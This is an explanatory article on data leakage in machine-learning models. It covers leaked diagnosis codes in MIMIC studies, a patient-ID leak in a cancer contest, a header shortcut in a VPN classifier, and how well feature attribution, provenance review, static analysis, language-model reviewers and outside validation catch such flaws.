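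Superficial injury of the cornea was 17th in the XGBoost ranking. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff record such minor injuries when a patient is fairly stable, so the code may indicate a low risk of death. But gain doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Sedated patients on ventilators can also get corneal injuries because their eyelids don't close fully, and in those patients the code would indicate a high risk.

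### Published models that used the same codes

To find out how common the mistake was, Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2024 for machine-learning studies that used MIMIC. They sorted the results by citations per year and took the first 100 studies that built a prediction model. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs.

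These were relatively well-cited papers, not a random sample. Two of the 37 appear to be the preprint and published version of one study, since they share their first three authors, topic and database. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies of private hospital data have the problem at least as often, because such data are usually more poorly documented, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this.

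Four of the 37 papers have "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparent" in their titles, so their readers might expect to be able to see a leak. Two of them show why a SHAP plot may not help readers see one.

Huang and Huang (2023), in *Dendrogram of transparent feature importance machine learning statistics*, trained XGBoost to predict death in hospital among 1,176 intensive-care patients with heart failure. Urine output, white-cell count, bicarbonate and platelets led their SHAP ranking, so the top of the plot showed ordinary measurements of the patient's body and no diagnosis codes. The inputs also included nine other medical conditions, such as diabetes and depression, which together accounted for only about 3% of the total gain. Chronic kidney disease alone made up two thirds of that.

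The ordinary measurements have a more serious timing problem. When a variable had several values, Huang and Huang used the average over the whole hospital stay. For a patient who died, the averages for white cells, bicarbonate and platelets could therefore include results from the last days of life. Nobody knows these averages until the stay is over. The tests themselves are generally available when a patient arrives, which is partly why Huang and Huang chose these variables. The 48-hour values in the pneumonia data had a similar flaw.

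Huang and Huang found the SHAP plots reassuring, noting that the associations agree with the medical literature. But the same associations would appear if the averages reflected each patient's final decline. The model's AUC was only 0.662, which shows that a modest score does not rule out leakage. The score is also imprecise because the test set had only 235 patients and probably about 30 deaths.

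Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of 28-day mortality*, studied patients with sepsis and a related clotting disorder. They used discharge codes to identify six other conditions, including diabetes and liver disease. Feature selection and expert review then reduced the inputs to 17, none of which was one of those six conditions. The vital signs and laboratory values came from the first 24 hours of intensive care. An organ failure score, the variation in red-cell size, and age ranked highest in the SHAP analysis.

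The final model thus contains no leaked diagnosis codes. The codes were only candidates for the model, but Ramadan and colleagues still count the study among their 37. Their figure of 40.2% therefore overstates the share of final models that depend on leaked codes. Determining by how much would require checking every paper.

Zhou and colleagues also excluded patients who spent less than 48 hours in intensive care, which they acknowledge may have removed some of the sickest. Their model uses data from the first 24 hours, when nobody can know for certain who will stay for 48. A SHAP ranking can't reveal this kind of flaw, because the flaw affects which rows are in the table, not which columns.

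### Acute and chronic codes

Some diagnosis codes describe facts that doctors know from the start, which matters when deciding what could replace a leaked code. Ramadan and colleagues give broken limbs and burns as examples of diagnoses that are clear soon after a patient arrives, and add that chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension often carry over from earlier visits.

| Type of code | Examples | When doctors usually know the fact |
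|---|---|---|
| Acute complication | Cardiac arrest, brain death | When it happens, often well into the stay |
| Decision about care | Palliative care, do-not-resuscitate status | When the decision is made, often after the patient has become worse |
| Injury that led to the admission | Broken limb, burn | On arrival or soon after |
| Chronic condition | Diabetes, hypertension | Usually before arrival |

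In MIMIC, staff finalize all four types after discharge, so a modeler who wants to include a patient's diabetes needs another source for it. Ramadan and colleagues suggest codes from earlier admissions, if nobody has since revised them in a dispute with an insurer. Patients who are new to the hospital have no such codes. Another option is a time-stamped problem list, the running list of diagnoses that doctors keep in a patient's record, but MIMIC doesn't include one.

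Chronic codes from the current admission may leak information about how the stay went, because that may affect which conditions are coded on the final list. The doctors almost certainly knew about the chronic conditions, and Ramadan and colleagues say that carried-over conditions can safely be assumed to be known, but a known condition may still not be coded.

Huang and Huang's data give some reason for concern. Eight of their nine conditions were less common among patients who died than among survivors, and five of those differences were statistically significant. Chronic kidney disease, for example, was recorded for 23% of the patients who died and 39% of survivors, and depression for 7% and 13%. The only condition more common among those who died was atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can begin during a critical illness.

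Chronic kidney disease is unlikely to protect anyone from dying of heart failure. One possible explanation is that staff coding the stay of a patient who died concentrate on acute complications and leave out some long-standing conditions. Ramadan and colleagues give a similar explanation for the corneal injuries. Another is that doctors send people with chronic diseases to intensive care when they are less severely ill, much as they may have admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia.

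If the first explanation is correct, the absence of a chronic code is a leak. A model that used only the kidney-disease column, and treated patients without the code as higher risk, would have an AUC of ½ + (0.385 − 0.233)/2 ≈ 0.58. That is a weak leak, but a model with dozens of chronic codes could combine many such leaks. In a glass-box model or a beeswarm plot, the leak would make a chronic disease look protective, so an auditor could easily mistake it for treatment confounding. Comparing the codes with a list of conditions from before the admission would help tell the two apart.

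### Rankings that agree with medical knowledge

Like most leaks, the drugs in the hypertension model and the averages in the heart-failure model are easy to overlook because their effects make medical sense.

*Comparative machine learning to predict acute kidney injury in traumatic brain injury* (2026) includes a SHAP plot for a model trained on MIMIC-IV in which urine output and mechanical ventilation rank highest. Low urine output greatly raises the predicted risk of kidney injury. The researchers describe the results as consistent with the clinical associations in their data. But low urine output is also one of the standard criteria for diagnosing acute kidney injury. The urine output feature is a leak if the researchers also used urine output from the same hours to define the outcome. If the feature comes from an earlier period, it may be a useful warning sign. The SHAP plot could look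 the same in either case, so an auditor would have to check the definition of the outcome and the hours that each measurement covers.

Modelers sometimes notice a problem in their own feature rankings, as Ben Ammar and Karamti did with age in their autism-screening data. They had already audited how the label was made, so they were looking for flaws. Ye and colleagues, who were looking for risk factors, may have read the drugs in their ranking as signs of heart disease.

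Studies often publish no feature ranking to check. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies of kidney-disease models, found that only 16 reported an explicit explanation method, even counting simple feature importance. In 122 of the studies, the task was to detect or classify disease that was already present. A published ranking would at least let a kidney specialist see how much such a model relied on the measurements that define the disease.

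Ramadan and colleagues recommend that every paper briefly state where each type of variable comes from and when it becomes available. This would expose the discharge codes in the MIMIC studies and the averages taken over a whole hospital stay, even if those features ranked low. It might not have exposed the hypertension drugs, because the prescriptions were on record by the time of prediction. Readers would also have needed to know how the researchers made sure that people without a diagnosis did not already have the disease.

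## Leaks in industry and competition models

Teams that win data-mining contests have good reason to describe the leaks they find, because the rules usually let them use anything in the data and a leak may have helped them win. A company that finds a leak in its own model has less reason to disclose it.

### Patient numbers in a cancer contest

For the KDD Cup 2008, Siemens Medical Solutions supplied mammogram training data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots and described each with 117 numbers, whose meaning Siemens didn't explain. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) report that the patient ID numbers fell into ranges with very different cancer rates.

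| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

A model that used only a patient's range would have an AUC of about 0.95 on these patients. The team chose the boundary at 4,870,000 after seeing who had cancer, but the pattern also held in the contest's test data.

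In the first of the contest's two tasks, teams ranked the spots by how likely they were to be cancer. The score was the area under a curve showing the share of cancer patients detected, measured between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image, so the maximum was 0.1. On data the team had held out, a linear model scored 0.0834 without the ID range and 0.0882 with it, which means it detected on average 83% and 88% of the cancer patients, respectively.

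The leak made far more difference in the second task, which was to list as many healthy patients as possible. A single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. Without the ID range, the team's models typically ranked a cancer patient among the first 200 or so. Adding it moved the first cancer patient to around position 1,100. The team submitted 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin.

Both of the team's written reports credit the discovery to exploratory data analysis, in which the modeler looks through the data with few preconceptions. In a later podcast interview, Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Claudia Perlich instead recalls that the team noticed "quite accidentally" that adding the patient ID improved the model's performance by about 30%. The 2008 report is probably the better evidence, because the gain on the first task was actually about 6% and Perlich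 also recalls the mammograms as MRI scans. Nobody found the leak by reading a feature ranking in either account. A ranking could have included the patient ID only if somebody had put it into the model, which few modelers would do.

Leaving out the ID would not have removed the leak. Perlich and colleagues trained a model to predict a patient's ID range from the 117 unexplained features, using only the spots that were not cancer so that the model couldn't infer the range from the cancers. The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. They conclude that any reasonable model could partly infer the group, perhaps from differences in how the machines were calibrated, and that every contestant's score was probably too high. Real differences between the groups of patients could also explain some of this result. But if models could already infer much of the group from the features,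 that would help explain why adding the ID range raised the first score so little.

SHAP would have helped little in finding this second leak, because nobody outside Siemens knew what the 117 features meant. Predicting each row's source is a better test, and an auditor can run it on any table that combines several sources.

The team guessed that the ID ranges corresponded to different medical institutions. The organizers later explained that they had combined examples from different time periods to get more cancer cases. The pattern was real, but, as with asthma in the pneumonia data, the team couldn't explain it from the data alone.

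### Deleted diagnoses in a pneumonia contest

The same team won a contest run by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, to identify patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The organizers deleted the pneumonia codes from the test records, so patients with no other diagnosis had records that were marked as medical but contained no diagnosis.

Rosset and colleagues estimate that this leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, slightly above the runner-up's final score of 0.83. Their own model scored 0.88 with or without the feature they had built to represent the leak, because their software for combining linked tables had apparently picked up the same information. A team could therefore have benefited from the leak without knowing about it.

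They found this leak by exploring the data too, but they point out that comparing two models could have revealed it. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80 when they treated the number of diagnosis codes as a quantity, and 0.88 when they treated each number as a separate category. The first model could only raise or lower the risk steadily with each additional code, whereas the second could assign a separate, high risk to patients with no codes. In a glass-box model, the shape function would probably have peaked at zero, and a reader would have wondered why patients without any diagnosis were so likely to have pneumonia.

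### Customer and sales models

Rosset and colleagues also describe a model that predicted which companies would buy IBM products. It used each company's dealings with IBM up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006, to predict purchases over the following year. The modelers later added text from the companies' websites, which appeared very useful. But they had only the current websites, not the versions from the end of 2006.

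When the modelers examined the text, they found that the sites often named IBM products the companies had bought, such as WebSphere, which runs web applications. A model would learn that the word "WebSphere" predicts a purchase, although the company had probably added it after buying the product. The modelers deleted the obvious product names by hand but acknowledged that subtler leaks might remain. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, which tests attribution on planted leaks, later retold the case and described the websites as archived, but archived copies from 2006 would have solved the problem.

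Finding the leak depended on reading the data and knowing how IBM's customers behave. A ranking of the most influential words might also have revealed it, since anyone at IBM would recognize "WebSphere". A ranking would help less with an indirect trace, such as a job advertisement for someone to maintain the new software.

In the Data Skeptic interview, Perlich describes a model, attributed to research at Amazon, that was meant to identify likely jewelry buyers from their purchases in other categories. Its best prospects were customers who had spent nothing in any other category. The database contained only people who had bought something, so a customer with no other purchases must have bought jewelry. This odd pattern seems to have exposed the leak, although Perlich doesn't explain how the researchers noticed it. The remedy is to use purchases up to a given date to predict jewelry purchases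 after it. Ghani and colleagues warn of a related mistake, choosing the training rows by something that happens later, such as including only people who go on to receive a social service.

Forecasts can leak through the way a modeler calculates a feature. The article *controlling leaks* describes a retail sales forecast in which one feature, the yearly growth in a category's market share, contained information from the future. It gives centered moving averages as another example. Suppose a model must forecast tomorrow's sales, *y*ₜ₊₁, and one input is the three-day average

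*m* = (*y*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ + *y*ₜ₊₁)/3

If the model also has the sales for yesterday and today, it can work out the answer exactly:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = 3*m* − *y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁

All three inputs have harmless names, but a linear model would give yesterday's and today's sales negative weights, as if good sales now meant poor sales tomorrow. That should make a reader suspicious. An average that ends with today's sales avoids the problem.

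Sometimes a model's predictions are implausible. Perlich recalls an advertising model that gave about 5% of people a more than 90% chance of clicking on an ad. Perlich was sure that nobody could predict clicks with such confidence and concluded that something was wrong, but doesn't name the cause. Perlich used business knowledge to question the model's output before anyone suspected a particular feature.

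### How Trustee extracts a decision tree

Network security has some of the most detailed examples of finding such flaws by explaining a model. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, a tool that approximates a black-box model with a decision tree small enough to read. It works as follows:

1. Run the black box on the training data and record its answers. The tree learns to predict these answers, not the true labels.
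2. Draw a random sample of the data, for example 30%, and fit a tree to part of it.
3. Test the tree on the rest of the sample. Wherever it disagrees with the black box, add another copy of the case to the data, with the black box's answer, so that later trees see more of these cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree that agrees best with the black box.
5. Cut this tree back to the branches that handle the most cases. Ten branches is a suggested starting point.
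6. Repeat the whole process about ten times and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues call the tree's agreement with the black box its fidelity. For classifiers, they measure it with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The last step reduces the chance that the final tree is an artifact of one random sample.

### A shortcut in a VPN classifier

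One published model examined with Trustee was a neural network that distinguished ordinary internet traffic from traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts it. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Its inputs were the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Trustee produced a decision tree with only three splits, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, that agreed with the network on every test case.

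Jacobs and colleagues then examined the raw recordings to identify these bytes. Each recording starts with 40 bytes of information about the recording itself. In ordinary traffic, the next bytes are an Ethernet header, which contains the machines' hardware addresses. About 90% of the VPN samples have no Ethernet header, so the internet protocol (IP) header begins there instead.

Byte 49 therefore holds different data in the two kinds of traffic. In most VPN samples it is the protocol number, which is 6 or 17. In ordinary traffic it is part of the sending machine's hardware address and can be any number from 0 to 255. The tree first splits the samples on whether byte 49 is at most 17. Two machines in the ordinary traffic had the values 2 and 13 there, and the tree uses byte 43 to pick out such exceptions.

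Like the patient ID in the cancer contest, the bytes exist before the prediction but reflect how somebody assembled the data, and they have nothing to do with encryption. An operator who recorded all traffic in the same format would not see the difference.

To test the explanation, Jacobs and colleagues changed bytes in the VPN samples and ran the network again.

| Bytes changed | Average F1 |
|---|---|
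| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes didn't affect the network's F1, whereas a network that worked like the tree would have misclassified all the VPN samples. The tree's perfect fidelity showed that three bytes were enough to reproduce the network's answers, but it didn't show that the network relied on them. Other header bytes carried the same information, like the redundant copies of a leaked hospital code.

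Changing the first 128 bytes, about 16% of the input, reduced the network's performance to roughly that of guessing. This is good evidence that the network depended on the headers, although some of the drop could be because the changed headers were unlike any in the training data. Retraining without the headers would be a cleaner test.

### When the tree and the model differ

The paper's Heartbleed example shows why an extracted tree needs checking. Heartbleed is an attack that makes a server send back data from its memory. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on a public dataset of simulated attacks, and it identified the held-out Heartbleed samples perfectly. The full extracted tree had 899 nodes. After they cut it to three branches, its first split identified Heartbleed by the size of the largest packet the server sent back.

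That is a sensible feature, because the attack makes the server send too much data. But the attacker in the recordings also kept the connection open between requests. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with similar packet sizes that closed the connection, and the forest missed all of them. The tree's rule should have caught these attacks if their packets were still above its cutoff. The forest probably also relied on connection timing, and the tree didn't show this because large packets and long connections always occurred together in the training data.

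This flaw came from too little variety in the dataset. It is not target leakage, since both features would be available in live use. Trustee still helped the researchers find it. They removed the packet-size feature, saw timing take its place in the tree, and went back to the recordings to find out why.

A third model used 4,480 features, each a single bit from a packet header, and had an F1 of 0.999. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. The attacks came from machines outside the network and the harmless traffic from machines inside it, so the counter revealed the class. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and other prominent ones in turn, and retrained the model each time. With only the optional settings of one protocol left, the F1 was still 0.990.

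*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes how researchers used Trustee to improve their data collection. Their first trees also relied on time to live, because nearly all the machines that produced harmless traffic on their university's network had the same value. After they changed the data collection, the next trees relied on a different header field, the initial window size in replies. After a second change, the third set of trees showed no obvious shortcuts.

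They also tried SHAP and LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. Both gave results consistent with the time-to-live shortcut, but the paper calls such evidence "necessary but not sufficient" to show that the models had learned it. The VPN experiment suggests that the same is true of evidence from Trustee's trees.

Jacobs and colleagues consider SHAP unsuitable for this kind of work because it explains individual predictions, so the conclusion can depend on which ones the analyst examines. Summarizing SHAP values over the whole dataset answers much of this objection. A tree does have the advantage of exact cutoffs. The cutoff of 17 for byte 49 was a useful clue for anyone who knew the protocol numbers, though a SHAP dependence plot would probably have shown a step at 17 too.

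Researchers are still finding possible shortcuts in the VPN data. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) reports that application-specific identifiers may reveal the class, and recommends inspecting the data or using explanation methods to find them. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) starts with the data instead of a trained model. It ranks features by their statistical dependence on the class, then tests suspicious ones by masking or zeroing them and measuring how the classifier's performance changes.

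### SHAP monitoring plots in hospital operations

Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to look for problems that appear after a model goes into use. They tested this in a simulated three-year deployment of the procedure-time model described earlier. They found a deliberate data error, a real recording fault and a change in medical practice, none of which was target leakage.

A monitoring plot shows how much one feature raises or lowers the model's error over time. Suppose the expected squared error for an operation is 400 when the model isn't given the room and 100 when it is, so the room contributes −300. If the records start listing the wrong room and the error with the room included rises to 1,000, the room contributes +600. SHAP averages such changes over all orders in which the features could be added.

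Lundberg and colleagues deliberately introduced an error by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the data. The total error did not visibly change, because these rooms handled only a small share of the procedures. In the plot for room 6, however, the contribution changed from negative to positive when the swap began. Monitoring how often each room appeared would have missed the swap if the two rooms were equally busy.

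The real fault was in the general anesthesia field mentioned earlier. At one hospital, a broken link between two parts of the record system had stopped an anesthesia note from filling in the field automatically, leaving it blank for some procedures.

The third plot followed a feature that marked a procedure for atrial fibrillation. The feature reduced the model's error at first, but gradually became less useful and eventually increased the error. The hospital had started using faster equipment and specialized staff, so these procedures took less time than they had in the training data. In this case and the anesthesia case, the plot showed which feature was involved and when, but the researchers had to go back to the hospital to learn the cause.

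A simulation of this kind would not expose a leaked discharge code. Staff have already filled in the code in the later records too, so it would keep reducing the error throughout the three years. The auditor would need to run the model on live data, where the field is still blank, and wait for the outcomes. The monitoring system would also have to save the inputs as they were when the model ran. If it took them from the database later, the code would be filled in and the leak would be hidden again.

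## What code review, documentation and outside testing catch

Auditors can also look for leaks by tracing each column to its source, reading the training code, or testing the model on patient data its developers never saw. These methods and feature attribution each reveal some flaws that the other misses.

### Provenance review

In a provenance review, the auditor establishes where each input came from and when it became available. This doesn't require a trained model, so a team can do it before modeling starts:

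1. Fix the prediction time, for example 24 hours after admission.
2. Write down the source of every column, including the fields behind any average, count or other calculated value.
3. Find the time at which the record system stored each value, and exclude anything stored after the prediction time.
4. Take a few patients, lay out their records in the order in which the system stored them, and check by hand that each training row contains only what was there at the prediction time.

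Ramadan and colleagues suggest using timelines like those in the last step to imitate live use. They also recommend involving clinicians, information technologists and data-warehouse staff, because all of them are needed to explain what the different timestamps mean.

An entry's clinical time is a poor substitute for its storage time. In *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten models built from the records of one children's hospital and noted that a nurse may hang a dose at 10:17 and chart it against the 10:00 order. That 17-minute gap hardly matters for a model that runs once a day, but it could matter for one that predicts a collapse within the hour.

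The present-on-admission flags mentioned in the first section are a more serious trap because they seem to solve the whole problem. A flag means that the patient had the condition on arrival, even if nobody knew about it yet. Suppose a patient arrives with a fever, and a scan on the third day shows an abscess that must have been there from the start. A coder who reads the chart after discharge will correctly mark the abscess as present on admission, but a model running on the first day could not have used that diagnosis. Filtering by the flag would remove the most obvious leaks, which are complications that began in the hospital, but would leave less obvious ones like the abscess in the table.

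Leaks can also arise while the modeler prepares the table. Hospital measurements come at irregular times, and many modelers convert them to an hourly grid. Ganatra and colleagues warn that this can put later information into earlier rows. They advise modelers to declare a prediction time, leave a gap between the last input and the outcome, and remove features recorded after the event. One of the ten models, which predicted death among children with respiratory disease, had no defined prediction time, so nobody can determine how much leakage it had.

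A provenance review treats every column alike, which is its main advantage over attribution. A code stored too late fails the storage-time check whether staff enter it for one patient in 500 or for half the ward, whereas a SHAP ranking would probably put the rare code far down the list. However, the review takes more labor as the number of columns grows, and it depends on people reading and believing the documentation. Dozens of research teams used MIMIC's discharge codes despite the warning in its documentation. A review of storage times would also have passed the blood-pressure drugs in the hypertension model, which were recorded in time, so the feature ranking was the better tool in that case.

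### How static analysis follows data through a notebook

Train-test contamination is a fault in the modeler's code, so it makes sense to look for it there. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a short program that generates 200 rows with 10,000 random features and a random yes/no label, keeps the 25 features most closely associated with the label, and only then splits the rows into training and test sets. Because the labels are random, the model should be right half the time. Its accuracy on the test rows is 0.76 because some of the 10,000 features match the labels by chance, and the program selected those features using the test labels as well as the training labels.

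Their tool finds such mistakes by static analysis, which means that it examines the code without running it. It was written for notebooks, the documents in which data scientists mix code with results, and it works in four stages:

1. Follow each table of data from variable to variable through the program.
2. Classify every operation on the way. Filling blanks with a fixed value treats each row separately and is safe. Computing an average or selecting features combines rows, so it can pass information between them. Some operations also create new rows from old ones.
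3. Find the commands that train or evaluate a model, and trace their data back to its origin.
4. Compare the resulting map with three patterns of leakage.

*Overlap leakage* means the model trains on test rows or on rows derived from them. *Preprocessing leakage* means the training data contain something calculated from the test rows, as in the random-data program. *Multi-test leakage* means the modeler evaluated on the same data repeatedly and kept none untouched for a final test. The code doesn't show which data the modeler meant to keep for the final test, so the tool treats any data used more than once as data for choosing between models.

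None of these patterns depends on what a column means, so renaming every column in a hospital table *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on wouldn't change the warnings. This lets the tool work on data its users don't understand, but the tool also can't distinguish a brain-death code from a patient's age. Yang and colleagues exclude label leakage for this reason. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts yearly salary from monthly salary. The code could be flawless, and only someone who knows what the two columns are would see the problem.

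Yang and colleagues labeled 100 notebooks by hand to measure the tool's accuracy. The tool could process 94 of them, which contained 59 leaks. It found 40 and raised one false alarm, so its precision was 97.6% and its recall, the share of leaks it found, was 67.8%. The paper's headline accuracy of 92.9% is less informative because it includes the many checks where there was no leak to find. The researchers also made mistakes, and corrected their own labels for seven notebooks after comparing them with the tool's results. The tool raised at least one warning for 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks. The rate was 33.0% for notebooks with course assignments and 16.2% for those with tutorials.

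In *LeakageDetector 2.0*, Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the same analysis into Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. Their extension highlights the faulty line and offers to rewrite it, using either a fixed recipe or an AI assistant. They relied on the 2022 accuracy figures rather than measuring the extension's detection accuracy, and their trial had three volunteers. The automatic repairs need checking. For multi-test leakage, the recipe inserts a placeholder for new test data, which the modeler still has to obtain. In the paper's example, the repaired program prepares the new data correctly but then scores the model on the unprepared version.

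A stricter approach is to try to prove that a program has no contamination. In *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković define training and test data as independent if changing one row of the original data can change either of them but never both. Suppose a program rescales the values 3, 9, 9 and 9 to run from 0 to 1, then uses the first two for training and the last two for testing. The test values are both 1. If the first value were 9 instead of 3, all four would be equal and the program would rescale them to 0. Changing a training row has also changed the test rows, so the program fails. On 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, their tool found 25 real leaks with a precision of 93%. Urban and colleagues leave target leakage to future work, for which they suggest adding an analysis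 of correlations. This would face the familiar difficulty that good predictors also correlate with the outcome.

### How much contamination adds to a score

A warning from one of these tools doesn't show whether the flaw matters. Sharma measured the effect of each flaw by training each model twice on the same split, once correctly and once with the flaw deliberately added. Eight datasets, five flaws, three types of model and five splits gave 600 paired comparisons.

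| Flaw | Average AUC added, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Feature selection before the split | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copies of test rows in the training data | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling before the split | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling blanks with the median before the split | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

The flaws that raised scores either used the labels of the test rows or included those rows in the training data. Scaling and filling in missing values used only the test rows' features. Static analysis tools report both scaling and feature selection as preprocessing leakage, so a modeler with a long list of warnings should first deal with the operations that use labels.

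Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postal code, with the average outcome of the people in it. If *c* people share a postal code, the column contains

(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*_c)/*c*

and when the calculation includes test rows, each test patient's own outcome supplies 1/*c* of that patient's input. With two people per category, this is half. Sharma used a random category with no real connection to the outcome and varied its size. For logistic regression, the gain was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 with fifty. (The encoding in the experiment also included some smoothing, which slightly reduces each person's share.)

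The averages may be too low for clinical data. Four of the eight datasets were so easy that correctly trained models had an AUC above 0.98, which left almost no room for the flaws to raise it. On a harder dataset, where the correct AUC was 0.703, target encoding added 9.79 points. But Sharma created the target-encoding and feature-selection flaws by adding random columns to the data, so the effects may differ in size with real columns.

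Attribution is poorly suited to finding these flaws. Suppose a random forest has memorized a test patient whose record was copied into the training data. It will predict that patient's outcome correctly from age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and SHAP will attribute the prediction to those features. The features are legitimate and the SHAP values are correct. In the benchmark, duplicates raised the AUC of random forests by 2.55 points and that of logistic regression by only 0.65, presumably because forests are better at memorizing individual rows. A feature plot for either model would show no suspicious column.

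Feature selection before the split is almost as hard to detect. In the random-data program, a ranking would correctly show that the model uses the 25 selected features. An auditor who knew they were random would be alarmed, but if they were measurements of gene activity, few people could tell that anything was wrong. Target encoding is somewhat easier to detect, because the contaminated column may rise in the ranking and someone may ask why postal code matters so much.

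### Language models as code reviewers

Static tools detect only the patterns they have rules for. A language model can also read comments, column names and documentation, so in principle it could flag a discharge code as well as a misplaced split, but most published tests concern contamination.

Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, used a large language model to write 66 questions about common mistakes in scientific code, and a small model that runs on the user's own computer to answer them. On the notebooks that Yang and colleagues had labeled, the tool found every case of preprocessing leakage, but about a third of its warnings were wrong. It found only 18% of multi-test leaks and no overlap leaks. Its accuracy was 97.7% on code written to test it. When Samsonau ran it on code from published research, a larger language model confirmed only 5 of its 21 most serious warnings, a group that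 includes data leakage.

Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, trained detectors on labeled code. The best detector scored 0.72 on F2, a combination of precision and recall that gives recall more weight, and outperformed a language model prompted with a few examples. Static analysis tools are still more precise for the patterns they cover.

A reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on what they can see. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes an experiment with 200 research projects produced by AI systems. In half of them, the researchers had altered the code so that the training data included the test set. A language model judging from the finished paper alone was right 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With the code and logs as well, it was right 80.0% of the time, catching 83% of the leaks and wrongly flagging 22%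 of the clean projects. If only one project in ten had a leak, those rates would give about 8 correct flags and 20 false ones per 100 projects, so a person would still have to check each flag.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. Varga gave six language models a paper that reported 99% accuracy at recognizing gestures from a drone, using data from six people. All six models concluded that the same people were probably in both the training and test sets. But Varga's prompt told them to check the results for leakage, and Varga didn't include a sound paper for comparison. The model in the 2025 experiment flagged 56% of the clean projects when it had only the paper, so agreement on one flawed paper is weak evidence that the models can tell flawed papers from sound ones.

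Newer models do better but are still unreliable. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one planted flaw. The best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, picked the sounder design in both orders of presentation for about 78–79% of 1,858 pairs. When models scored each design separately, which is closer to what an auditor does, Opus 5 scored the original higher only 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One model preferred a design with a small leak because the leak was disclosed. Only 2.8% of the pairs, about 52, involved data leakage, and the models judged written plans, not code. The study is therefore better evidence about general methodological judgment than about leak detection.

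Some developers try to stop contamination before it affects a result. *MLE-STAR* (2025), a system that writes machine-learning programs, extracts each program's data-preparation code, uses a language model to check it for leakage, and corrects any leakage found before running the program. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) proposes rejecting an invalid sequence of steps when a program attempts it. It argues that this matters more as AI writes more of the code, because language models asked to build a classifier tend to evaluate it on the test set, as most of their training examples do.

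None of these evaluations separately measures how well a language model recognizes a clinical column that staff fill in after the prediction would be made. A current model might well catch the discharge codes if it had MIMIC's documentation, which includes the warning. With only the source code and a column called "diagnosis", it would have to guess when staff fill in that column.

### Why next year's data can contain the same leak

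Many modelers regard a test on later patients as the strictest test they can run with their own records. It exposes contamination well, because patients who arrived after training ended can't have influenced the model. It also shows whether the model has learned care practices that have since changed. Ganatra and colleagues recommend such tests and found that none of the ten pediatric models had been tested this way.

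This test does not detect a leaked column if staff keep recording it the same way. The first section's invented discharge code, which appears for 60% of the patients who died, gives an AUC of 0.795 by itself. The next year, coders again add it after discharge for about the same shares of patients. The new records already contain the code when the modeler extracts them, so the AUC is again about 0.795. The hypertension model's validation on the following year's records had this weakness.

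Public hospital databases shift patients' dates to protect privacy, which makes the test harder to run. In the pediatric database, each patient's dates are shifted by a different amount, so sorting admissions by date doesn't put them in their true order. MIMIC shifts dates too, so the date-ordered split in the discharge-code experiment may have been closer to a random one. Even a true split by year, though, would not have removed the codes.

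Testing at another hospital helps reveal leakage if that hospital records data differently. If its coders used the invented code for only 40% of deaths, the AUC would fall to 0.695. The researchers would see the drop, but they might attribute it to differences in patients or equipment. If both hospitals follow the same national coding rules, the AUC may not fall at all.

### What the sepsis evaluations found

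The best-known outside test of a hospital model examined a sepsis model made by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic included the model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

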